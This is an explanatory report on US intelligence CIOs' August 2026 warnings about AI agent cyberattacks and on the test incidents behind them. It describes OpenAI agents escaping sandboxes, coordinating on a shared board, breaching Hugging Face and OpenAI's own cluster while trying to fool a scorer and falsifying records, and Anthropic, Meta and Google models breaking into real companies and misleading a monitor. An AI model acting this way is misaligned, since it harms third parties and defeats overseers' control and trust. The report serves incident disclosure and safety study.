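# The intelligence CIOs' August 2026 warning about autonomous AI agents and cyberattacks

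## What the intelligence CIOs said in Tampa

At a conference in Tampa, Florida, on 10 August 2026, the chief information officers (CIOs) of several US intelligence and defence organisations discussed cyberattacks by AI agents. A CIO is responsible for an organisation's computer systems and networks. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps without a person directing each one. Edacheril Mathew, CIO of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), predicted that agents rather than people would carry out major cyberattacks in future. Other speakers focused on how AI is already finding software flaws so fast that their staff struggle to keep up with the repairs.

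The CIOs spoke at DoDIIS (Department of Defense Intelligence Information System) Worldwide, an information technology conference that the DIA has run for more than 20 years. The 2026 conference ran from 9 to 12 August and combined talks with a trade fair. GovEvents' *2026 DoDIIS Worldwide Conference*, the event notice, advertised hundreds of vendors, a $749 fee for people from industry and free entry for US government employees. NITAAC's *Tradeshow* (2026), a listing by a federal technology-purchasing office that exhibited there, gives the theme as "DIA Next: Intelligence Technologies for Battlespace Lethality". Officials at such an event are speaking partly to companies that hope to sell to them, so a warning can also indicate what they want to buy.

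Douglas Cossa moderated the panel. Cossa is CIO for the whole intelligence community, the 18 US government organisations that do intelligence work, and sits in the office that coordinates them, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Three of the other speakers figure in the press coverage:

- Mathew's agency, the DIA, studies foreign armed forces for US commanders and defence officials. Its CIO also oversees the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the top-secret network that intelligence and defence bodies share.
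- Roger Greenwell is CIO of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs communications and networks for the armed forces. DISA is a defence agency and not one of the 18 intelligence organisations.
- Mark Chatelain is CIO of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and intelligence out of satellite and aerial imagery.

They know one another's networks well. Cossa held Mathew's job before moving up. That post comes with more than 4,000 staff and responsibility for JWICS, according to a biography from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. Cossa, Greenwell and Chatelain all sat on the conference's CIO panel in October 2024.

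### The surviving accounts

The public knows the discussion mainly through trade journalism. The fullest account is GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, which combines short quotations with paraphrase. Two days after the panel, Bennet (2026) summarised that article for the news site ExecutiveGov under the same title, *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*. The summary added no new quotations, so the two articles amount to one source. It also circulates as *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*, but neither article quotes any official using the phrase "reshaping cyber threat landscape".

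*Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’* (2026) quotes Greenwell more fully, and *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) does the same for Cossa. Both are Breaking Defense articles from the conference. Shrader's blog post, *The Top 5 Insights for Government from DoDIIS 2026* (2026), contains details that appear nowhere else. Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, published the post, and it ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team.

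These accounts do not always agree on who said what. Shrader credits Mathew with the idea that AI should respond to an intrusion within microseconds, while GovCIO Media & Research links it to Chatelain. Breaking Defense reports that Mathew told a story about a flaw that a DIA tool found, and Shrader attributes a similar story, set at the NGA, to Cossa. Both men may have told one. Breaking Defense also spells Mathew's name "Matthew", while the Department of War (2026), the US administration's current name for the Department of Defense, spells it "Mathew".

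A recording would settle most of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency posted one from the 2024 conference, just over an hour long, titled *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2024 Day Two, Part 2* (2024). DVIDS, the US military's media service, has a page for the 2026 conference, *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2026*, with seven videos and 56 photographs, including one of the panel on stage. None of the written accounts mentions a recording or a transcript. Because reporters were in the room, the officials could not have cited any classified evidence they may have seen.

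### Flaws, exploits and patches

An agent differs from a chatbot in that software carries out actions the model proposes, such as scanning a machine or opening a file. The software returns the result of each action, which the model uses to choose the next one. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), an overview for the US defence department, describes agents as systems that can "act with minimal human intervention".

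To find out how well an agent can hack, its developers have to let it attack something. They usually do this in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the program from other systems. The sandbox's own software or settings can be faulty.

Mathew's story about the DIA tool illustrates the other terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. According to Breaking Defense, the tool found a zero-day vulnerability in a company's product, meaning one that has no fix because the maker does not yet know about it. An attacker who found the same flaw first could have written an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or cause harm. The DIA alerted the company, and several weeks later the company issued a patch, a software change meant to remove a vulnerability. A second scan by the DIA showed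 that the patch did not work, and officials had to go back to the company before the flaw was fixed.

Even when a defender finds a software flaw first and reports it immediately, the flaw can remain open to attack for weeks. AI that searches code quickly helps both attackers and defenders during that time, and the CIOs worry that attackers will make better use of it.

### Three meanings of an "AI agent attack"

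People in this debate use the phrase for quite different events.

In an assisted attack, a human hacker carries out the break-in and uses AI for tasks such as searching a program for flaws. The number of skilled hackers still limits how many attacks can happen at once.

In an ordered attack, a person chooses the purpose and an agent carries out most of the attack. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported Anthropic's announcement that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI model, Claude, for a largely automated cyberattack of this kind. One operator could in principle run many such intrusions at once. But an intelligence agency can still study the adversary's motives, and other countries can threaten or sanction the government behind the attack.

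An AI agent can break into a system without any adversary ordering it to, because the break-in helps with an ordinary task someone gave it. The agent may belong to a friendly company or to the victim. Watching foreign hackers gives no warning of such a break-in, and there is nobody to deter.

Mathew forecast "major cyberattacks", which most listeners would take to mean attacks that somebody wanted, but the evidence was of break-ins that nobody had ordered.

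### What each official claimed

The main claims are reports of what has happened, predictions, and descriptions of what an agency is building or would like to buy.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew | AI systems under test escaped their sandboxes and shared information | Observation, second-hand | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Mathew | Agents took full control of an organisation's systems in 13 hours | Observation, second-hand | Shrader |
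| Mathew | Agents will carry out major cyberattacks | Forecast, no date | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Greenwell | Adversaries use AI to look for flaws in US software | Observation, no case named | Breaking Defense |
| Greenwell | Systems should take patches without stopping work | Plan, with industry | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Chatelain | Networks should respond to intruders within microseconds | Aspiration | GovCIO Media & Research |
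| Cossa | The surge of patches will last at least two years | Forecast | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Cossa | Trials of a shared identity service begin in autumn 2026 | Plan | Breaking Defense |

Mathew began with recent incidents at three AI companies, which GovCIO Media & Research does not name. AI systems that were supposed to pass a cybersecurity test had broken out of their sandboxes to gather more information. Mathew was more troubled that they had communicated with one another on their own. Shrader adds that agents left each other notes about escaping and discussed attacking an outside platform to get what they needed for their assignment. This description fits a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

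Mathew then made a forecast, of which the article quotes only the words "it will be AI agents". The reporter introduces the quote by writing that future major attacks *may* not come directly from humans, so it is hard to tell whether Mathew was describing a possibility or something close to a certainty. The accounts give no date and no threshold for what counts as major, so no event could prove the forecast wrong.

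It also doesn't follow from the incidents alone, which are evidence that agents can get out of a test environment and into other people's systems. For a major attack, a hostile government or criminal group would have to direct agents of similar ability at a target, or an agent with a harmless task would have to do great damage by accident. Mathew seems to have had accidents in mind at least part of the time. Shrader reports a warning about "shadow AI agents", the successor to "shadow IT", which is equipment and software that employees use without approval. The warning was that a single agent with bad settings or poor instructions could set off failures across hundreds of organisations. Mathew said roughly 600 organisations were connected to JWICS and called for clear limits on what agents may do there.

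The most striking figure attributed to Mathew is also the least supported. Shrader writes in the post that AI agents took 13 hours to gain "complete root access" (full administrative control) to an organisation's infrastructure, which once took a team of highly skilled attackers. Shrader does not name the organisation, say who launched the agents or give a source, and the journalists who covered the panel did not report the figure.

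Greenwell described AI-assisted attacks as already happening. Breaking Defense quoted Greenwell as saying that "our adversaries are using these capabilities to look for inherent vulnerabilities" in government and commercial software. Greenwell named no adversary or incident, which is normal for an official speaking in public, but it means outsiders can't check the claim. Greenwell also said that software companies are searching their own code with new intensity and issuing patches "at a rate that we've never seen before". This is easier to believe because Greenwell's own staff at DISA have to install the patches.

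Installing a patch often means stopping the system, and some of these systems carry information to people making decisions in a crisis. "We can't afford the downtime," Greenwell said. DISA wants industry's help in getting products that can be patched while they keep running. Colin Hankey, the State Department CIO responsible for its intelligence arm, told the conference that officials no longer have time to work out exactly what each patch will do before installing it, so for now they have to "accept a little more risk".

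Chatelain said that the NGA had successfully brought AI into its main work, but that cyber defence was harder. The aim is for AI to spot threats in network telemetry, the continuous records that machines and networks produce about their own activity, and for systems to react within microseconds. "We've got to have a pacemaker basically built into our systems," Chatelain said. The comparison fits because a pacemaker corrects a heartbeat without waiting for a human decision. Taken literally, microseconds rule out the kind of AI that the rest of the panel was discussing, because a large language model needs at least milliseconds to produce a single word. Such a fast reaction would have to come from simple rules or small detectors prepared beforehand. Another GovCIO Media & Research article, *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026* (2026), describes the NGA as only beginning to apply AI to cybersecurity.

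Cossa was the least interested in new technology. Cossa said many IT problems come from an organisation's culture, citing employees who change systems without permission or without telling anyone. Agencies guard against this with change management, the process of reviewing, approving and recording changes to their systems. Automated repair strains that process because software can make thousands of changes in a short time, and Cossa concluded that agencies would have to automate parts of the review as well. First, they need to know what hardware and software they own and where it is. Cossa, a CIO for the whole intelligence community, still calls this "one of the most fundamental questions", which suggests that some agencies cannot yet answer it. Cossa also expected agencies to be "surging patches for at least two years", but GovCIO Media & Research gives no reasoning for the figure.

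Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request for access, wherever it comes from, and grants only what is needed. Agents inside the government's own networks need wide access to data and tools to work independently, and Cossa said that this had "completely spun ZeroTrust on its head". The proposed remedy starts with identifying each agent. Agencies have no common system for establishing which agent is making a request, who it works for and what it may access, and Cossa's office is paying for one. Breaking Defense compares the result to a digital birth certificate.

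James Grimsley, deputy CIO of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, told the conference that securing agents feels manageable today mostly because few organisations run them on their networks, Shrader reports. The DIA, whose CIO gave the starkest warning about agents, is already testing an agent platform that continuously scans its systems and patches the flaws it finds.

### How large the warning loomed

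In remarks on the same Monday, which GovCIO Media & Research covered separately in *DIA Outlines 6 Tech Priorities for Machine-Speed Intelligence*, Mathew said that if listeners remembered one thing, it should be that "we have to get to post-quantum encryption". Much of today's encryption uses pairs of keys, one public and one secret, and is secure because the secret key is hard to work out from the public one. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work it out, then read protected messages and forge the digital signatures that computers use to recognise genuine software. This forgery is probably what Mathew meant by a threat of undetectable malware. Post-quantum encryption uses mathematics that such a computer should not be able to undo. Mathew called this "our digital enigma moment" and said that democracy might be at stake, a stronger warning than any about agents in the accounts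 of the CIO panel.

The DIA's director, Lt. Gen. James Adams, listed six technologies that the agency wants from its partners. They include mature zero trust, shared security services and improvements to JWICS, all of which would help against an agent, but the list has no separate item for defence against AI agents. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The USA Is Building a Digital Intelligence Network* (2026), which recounts Adams's speech in some detail, does not mention attacks by agents. GovCIO Media & Research, which had broken the story, also left them out of its five takeaways from the conference.

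Other officials gave warnings similar to Mathew's. Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told the conference that networks must detect a break-in "in minutes and not months" and defend themselves automatically, with "agentic defense against agentic offense". In May, Dan Richard, a CIA technology official, had urged federal agencies to treat AI models with advanced hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a turning point, according to Defense One's *AI-powered cyber effects are 'moving so fast, it’s scary'* (2026). A month after the Tampa conference, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, a Pentagon cyber defence commander, called the ways an adversary could use cyber agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

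Breaking Defense judged that the more mundane worry, AI-driven attacks and the patching they force on everyone, dominated the week in Tampa. Its reporter heard much the same complaint from officials at DISA, the State Department, the DIA, Strategic Command and Transportation Command, who look after very different systems.

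## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Mathew's two most specific details, the notes between agents and the 13-hour takeover, seem to come from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents that broke in, but nobody had told them to attack the site, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI gave a talk about it at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August and released a long technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the findings of an outside inquiry the same day.

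### A message board that nobody planned

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and meant most of them to work alone, but they shared an internal store from which they could install software packages. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online, and left a file in the store in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file about proteins left a note in the store asking whether anyone had it.

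Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May some of the agents had reached the internet without permission. On 11 June OpenAI began training a new experimental model, which it described as highly persistent. This model had access to the same store and the messages in it, and it later did most of the damage. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

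By late June, agents taking a hacking test had gained administrator control of the store. Their traffic overloaded and crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

The message board returned in a new form on 8 July. An agent with an impossible task asked for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Over the same few days, agents got past the network controls that should have kept them off the internet.

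### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit. To prove success, it has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Stuck agents began looking for help elsewhere, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find material about the test.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents extracted some of the company's own credentials from a Hugging Face server. By the afternoon they were running commands on the company's machines. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly joined in.

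METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the experimental model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the agents looked for ways in, others collected credentials, and a few mostly assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent asking the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out, and others waiting for its signal. But the agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* cites an assessment that they repeated finished tasks, issued incoherent commands and often failed to hide what they were doing.

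According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected keys to databases, cloud accounts, the staff messaging system and the company's private network. They changed one private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

The attack had little effect on customers. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces their summary, which lists five customer datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. Judging by their names and files, all five seem connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also read some technical records of customers' search queries. Hugging Face still had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure,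 according to Mexico Business News.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July, so it is hard to say how well its defenders would have done against the full attack.

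### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, said the company did not know which model was behind it, and reported that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face believed this was the "agentic attacker" that the security industry had been predicting. To the victim, an accident at an American AI company looked just like a deliberate campaign. An intelligence agency asked to name the culprit that week would have had the same difficulty.

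OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's research computers from 9 July, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI manages as one. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a different experimental model and reused material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

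This activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alarm on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

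### The missed alerts

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had forbidden internet access | None recorded in OpenAI's report |
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were scanning the research network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
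| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of the package store | Staff rebuilt the store; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Someone or something was misusing internal credentials | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's report supports the main points, but gives 27 June, a month later, as the date of the explicit advice to continue.

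That entry is the most damaging. The people on call that day had already connected the scanning, the test and the message board, yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage eight days later. The company's monitoring had worked, at least in part, but its findings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

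In response, OpenAI shut down the experimental model, locked away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stopped training models derived from it. Agents doing high-risk work must now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, behind two independent layers of network control. OpenAI is also extending a system that reads models' written reasoning and flags signs of cheating or escape. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the test would probably have stopped on 27 June.

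OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was assessing its own fixes and already knew exactly what to look for, and METR's inquiry did not cover the claim. Some of the tools, such as one that would automatically end a test when nobody answers a page, were still in development when OpenAI published its report.

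Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped and spread through other people's computers. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A criminal case would be difficult because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. A civil case can be based on carelessness, and the alerts of May and June would be obvious evidence.

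### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's investigators came to a different view. The main evidence is the text the models write as they reason before acting. "Belief" and "motive" here are shorthand for what that text contains.

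Within hours of the board's return, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task, so stolen answers were of little use to them. But they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

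OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and scored only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had on the first night. OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve their scores.

METR's version is the more worrying of the two for anyone defending a network. An agent that wants an answer key can stop once it finds one. In METR's version, the agents were looking for information about a check that nobody had built, so they would not have found it however much access they gained. Hugging Face also could not have predicted the attack by asking who would want its data.

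Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded the wrong habits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and got a good score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

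METR found that agents with different tasks joined the attack because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Pooling results let the group reach goals that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. This supports Mathew's particular worry about agents communicating.

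### What six days could establish

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The team had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR estimates these cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

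The bigger problem was the length of the records. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had falsified some entries while testing ways to mislead the scorer. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious.

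I trust the counts and the order of events more than the account of motive, which depends more on summaries that no person fully checked.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, chose its dates and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR writes that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. The team did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, or the later takeover of OpenAI's research computers. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, a plain-English retelling, calls the takeover even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own account is the main source on the takeover for now.

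### Where Mathew's details came from

Mathew spoke on 10 August, five days after the Black Hat talk and more than two weeks before the two long reports came out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarised the talk from its video, and the opening events match what Shrader heard in Tampa. In both accounts, an agent has a simple task but no internet access, and agents then exchange notes as they look for a way round the problem. Shrader's "recent forensic research" is almost certainly that talk, or coverage of it.

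The 13 hours probably come from the same incident. In Willison's timeline, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control across several clusters "in under 13 hours". OpenAI's technical report later repeated the figure. Willison notes that Hugging Face had already told this part of the story, so the figure may have originated in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline it published on 27 July. Shrader presents the 13 hours as a separate case, so a reader of the blog post would count two incidents, but the number, the outcome and the timing all fit this one. It is unclear whether Mathew or Shrader split it in two.

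The 13-hour count starts on the afternoon of 11 July, when the agents could already run commands on a Hugging Face machine. They had obtained the company's credentials more than 11 hours earlier, and had been looking for a way into restricted material there since 9 July. Shrader's description of "complete root access" to the organisation's infrastructure also goes beyond what OpenAI reports, which is high-level access to several clusters and confirmed full control of at least one machine. Hundreds of agents were working at once, so the 13 hours represent thousands of hours of agent activity.

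### What the break-in proves

The incident proves that AI agents can break into a real company's working systems with nobody directing them. When the story broke, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's framing as marketing until someone corroborated it. That was sensible advice, but there is now corroboration from Hugging Face's logs, which recorded the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, and from METR, which read the agents' own records.

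SANS also considered the methods ordinary and only the autonomy new. It pointed out that the strongest models solved just 10–20% of tasks in tests such as ExploitGym, but that point is now weaker. By OpenAI's count, its models had between them produced a correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks at least once, although over many attempts.

"Nobody directing them" is true of these agents only in a limited sense. People had told them to hack something, given them very large computing budgets and left working passwords on the internet where the agents could find them.

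A sceptic can fairly object that the main model involved was an unreleased prototype, running without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software can cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, played a smaller part, also with reduced safeguards. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face machine by repeating a method that another agent had found, but its attempts to go further failed. On this view, the incident is strong evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests but weaker evidence about the agents that most organisations will encounter.

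The tendency to cheat is not limited to one prototype. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat in its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of runs.

The argument is much weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who controls the model can leave the safeguards off. OpenAI expects hostile groups to adopt collectives of agents and calls such attacks "a credible near-term threat" to companies. It also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar ability soon. OpenAI sells AI for defence, so it has an interest in making these claims, but it has also seen more of these agents than anyone else.

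Cost may slow this down. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyse the records, and running tens of thousands of agents for days must have taken far more computing power than most criminal groups can afford. A government could pay for it, but the Hugging Face case cannot show whether one has, because the people running these agents were evaluating them.

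## Test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It found three break-ins within two days and a fourth in August. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems. All of these tests used an environment from Irregular, an independent firm that evaluates how well AI models can hack. A configuration error had left that environment open to the internet.

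At Anthropic and Google the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden flag. Meta's statement gave less detail about its test. The break-ins became public in this order:

| Public in 2026 | Model | Outside system | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared the fictional target's name | Took credentials and user data, deleted records | Anthropic's July review |
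| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, then a security company's database | Malicious code ran on 15 machines; one leaked credentials | Anthropic's July review |
| 30 July | Internal Anthropic research model | Strangers' servers and cloud accounts | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script | Anthropic's July review |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse Spark | An unnamed company | Reportedly changed an internal system | Irregular told Meta |
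| 9 September | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine | Took administrator access, read one person's data | In August Anthropic noticed test records that its July review had missed |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini | Three companies | Unauthorised access; reportedly took no data | Irregular told Google in late July |

### What the models did

Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. This mistake occurred in four separate runs of the test. In the worst of them, the model found 433 users, downloaded their email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called this the most serious impact of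 the three cases the company then knew about.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, to get its fictional target to install it. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real machines had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which download new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

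The other two models lost access to their targets. The research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines looking for it and broke into some that belonged to strangers, stopping when it recognised a real company's name. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline and tried to quit the exercise, but another configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried to quit seven more times and eventually got into a stranger's machine, which it misidentified as part of the exercise.

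Impossible tasks were also a large part of the cause at OpenAI, and Anthropic has some evidence that allowing models to end such tasks would have helped. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a new instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered its target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time.

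Less is public about Meta's case. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's statement that Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems after an error by Irregular gave it internet access. The claim that the model changed something in those systems comes from The Information, a technology news site. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

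Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's test also involved a fictional company with a real namesake. Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials left in a public repository in the other two. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google warned the three companies, but The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to tell the public. Google confirmed the incidents only when The Wall Street Journal reported them.

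Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real. That may be right, but Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its research model had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

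### Why the models treated real systems as fake

Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open connection, and a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the problem until Anthropic's review. Anthropic concedes that checking every path to the internet beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, could have revealed it.

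On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed what they had been told. It withdrew most of that defence on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which says Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

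The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the attack, the model's written reasoning clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

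Anthropic also replayed the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, so the model's view of whether the target was real was not driving its decision. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped that line of attack, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

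Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It stated in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

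A clear instruction does not reliably solve the problem. Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 by adding a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start has a long time to lose its effect.

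### No concealment, but a misled monitor

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, agents tested ways to mislead the scorer.

The finding has some weaknesses. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave weak evidence, which Anthropic considers inconclusive, that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed. Anthropic was also judging its own products, largely with other AI models as graders. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

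An AI agent's harmful actions can be hard to detect even when the agent is honest. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through an AI monitor that reviews agents' activity after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The monitor classed the activity as harmless because of the model's repeated remarks about a simulation. With those remarks removed, it flagged about half. AI systems that supervise agents should probably review some actions without the agents' explanations.

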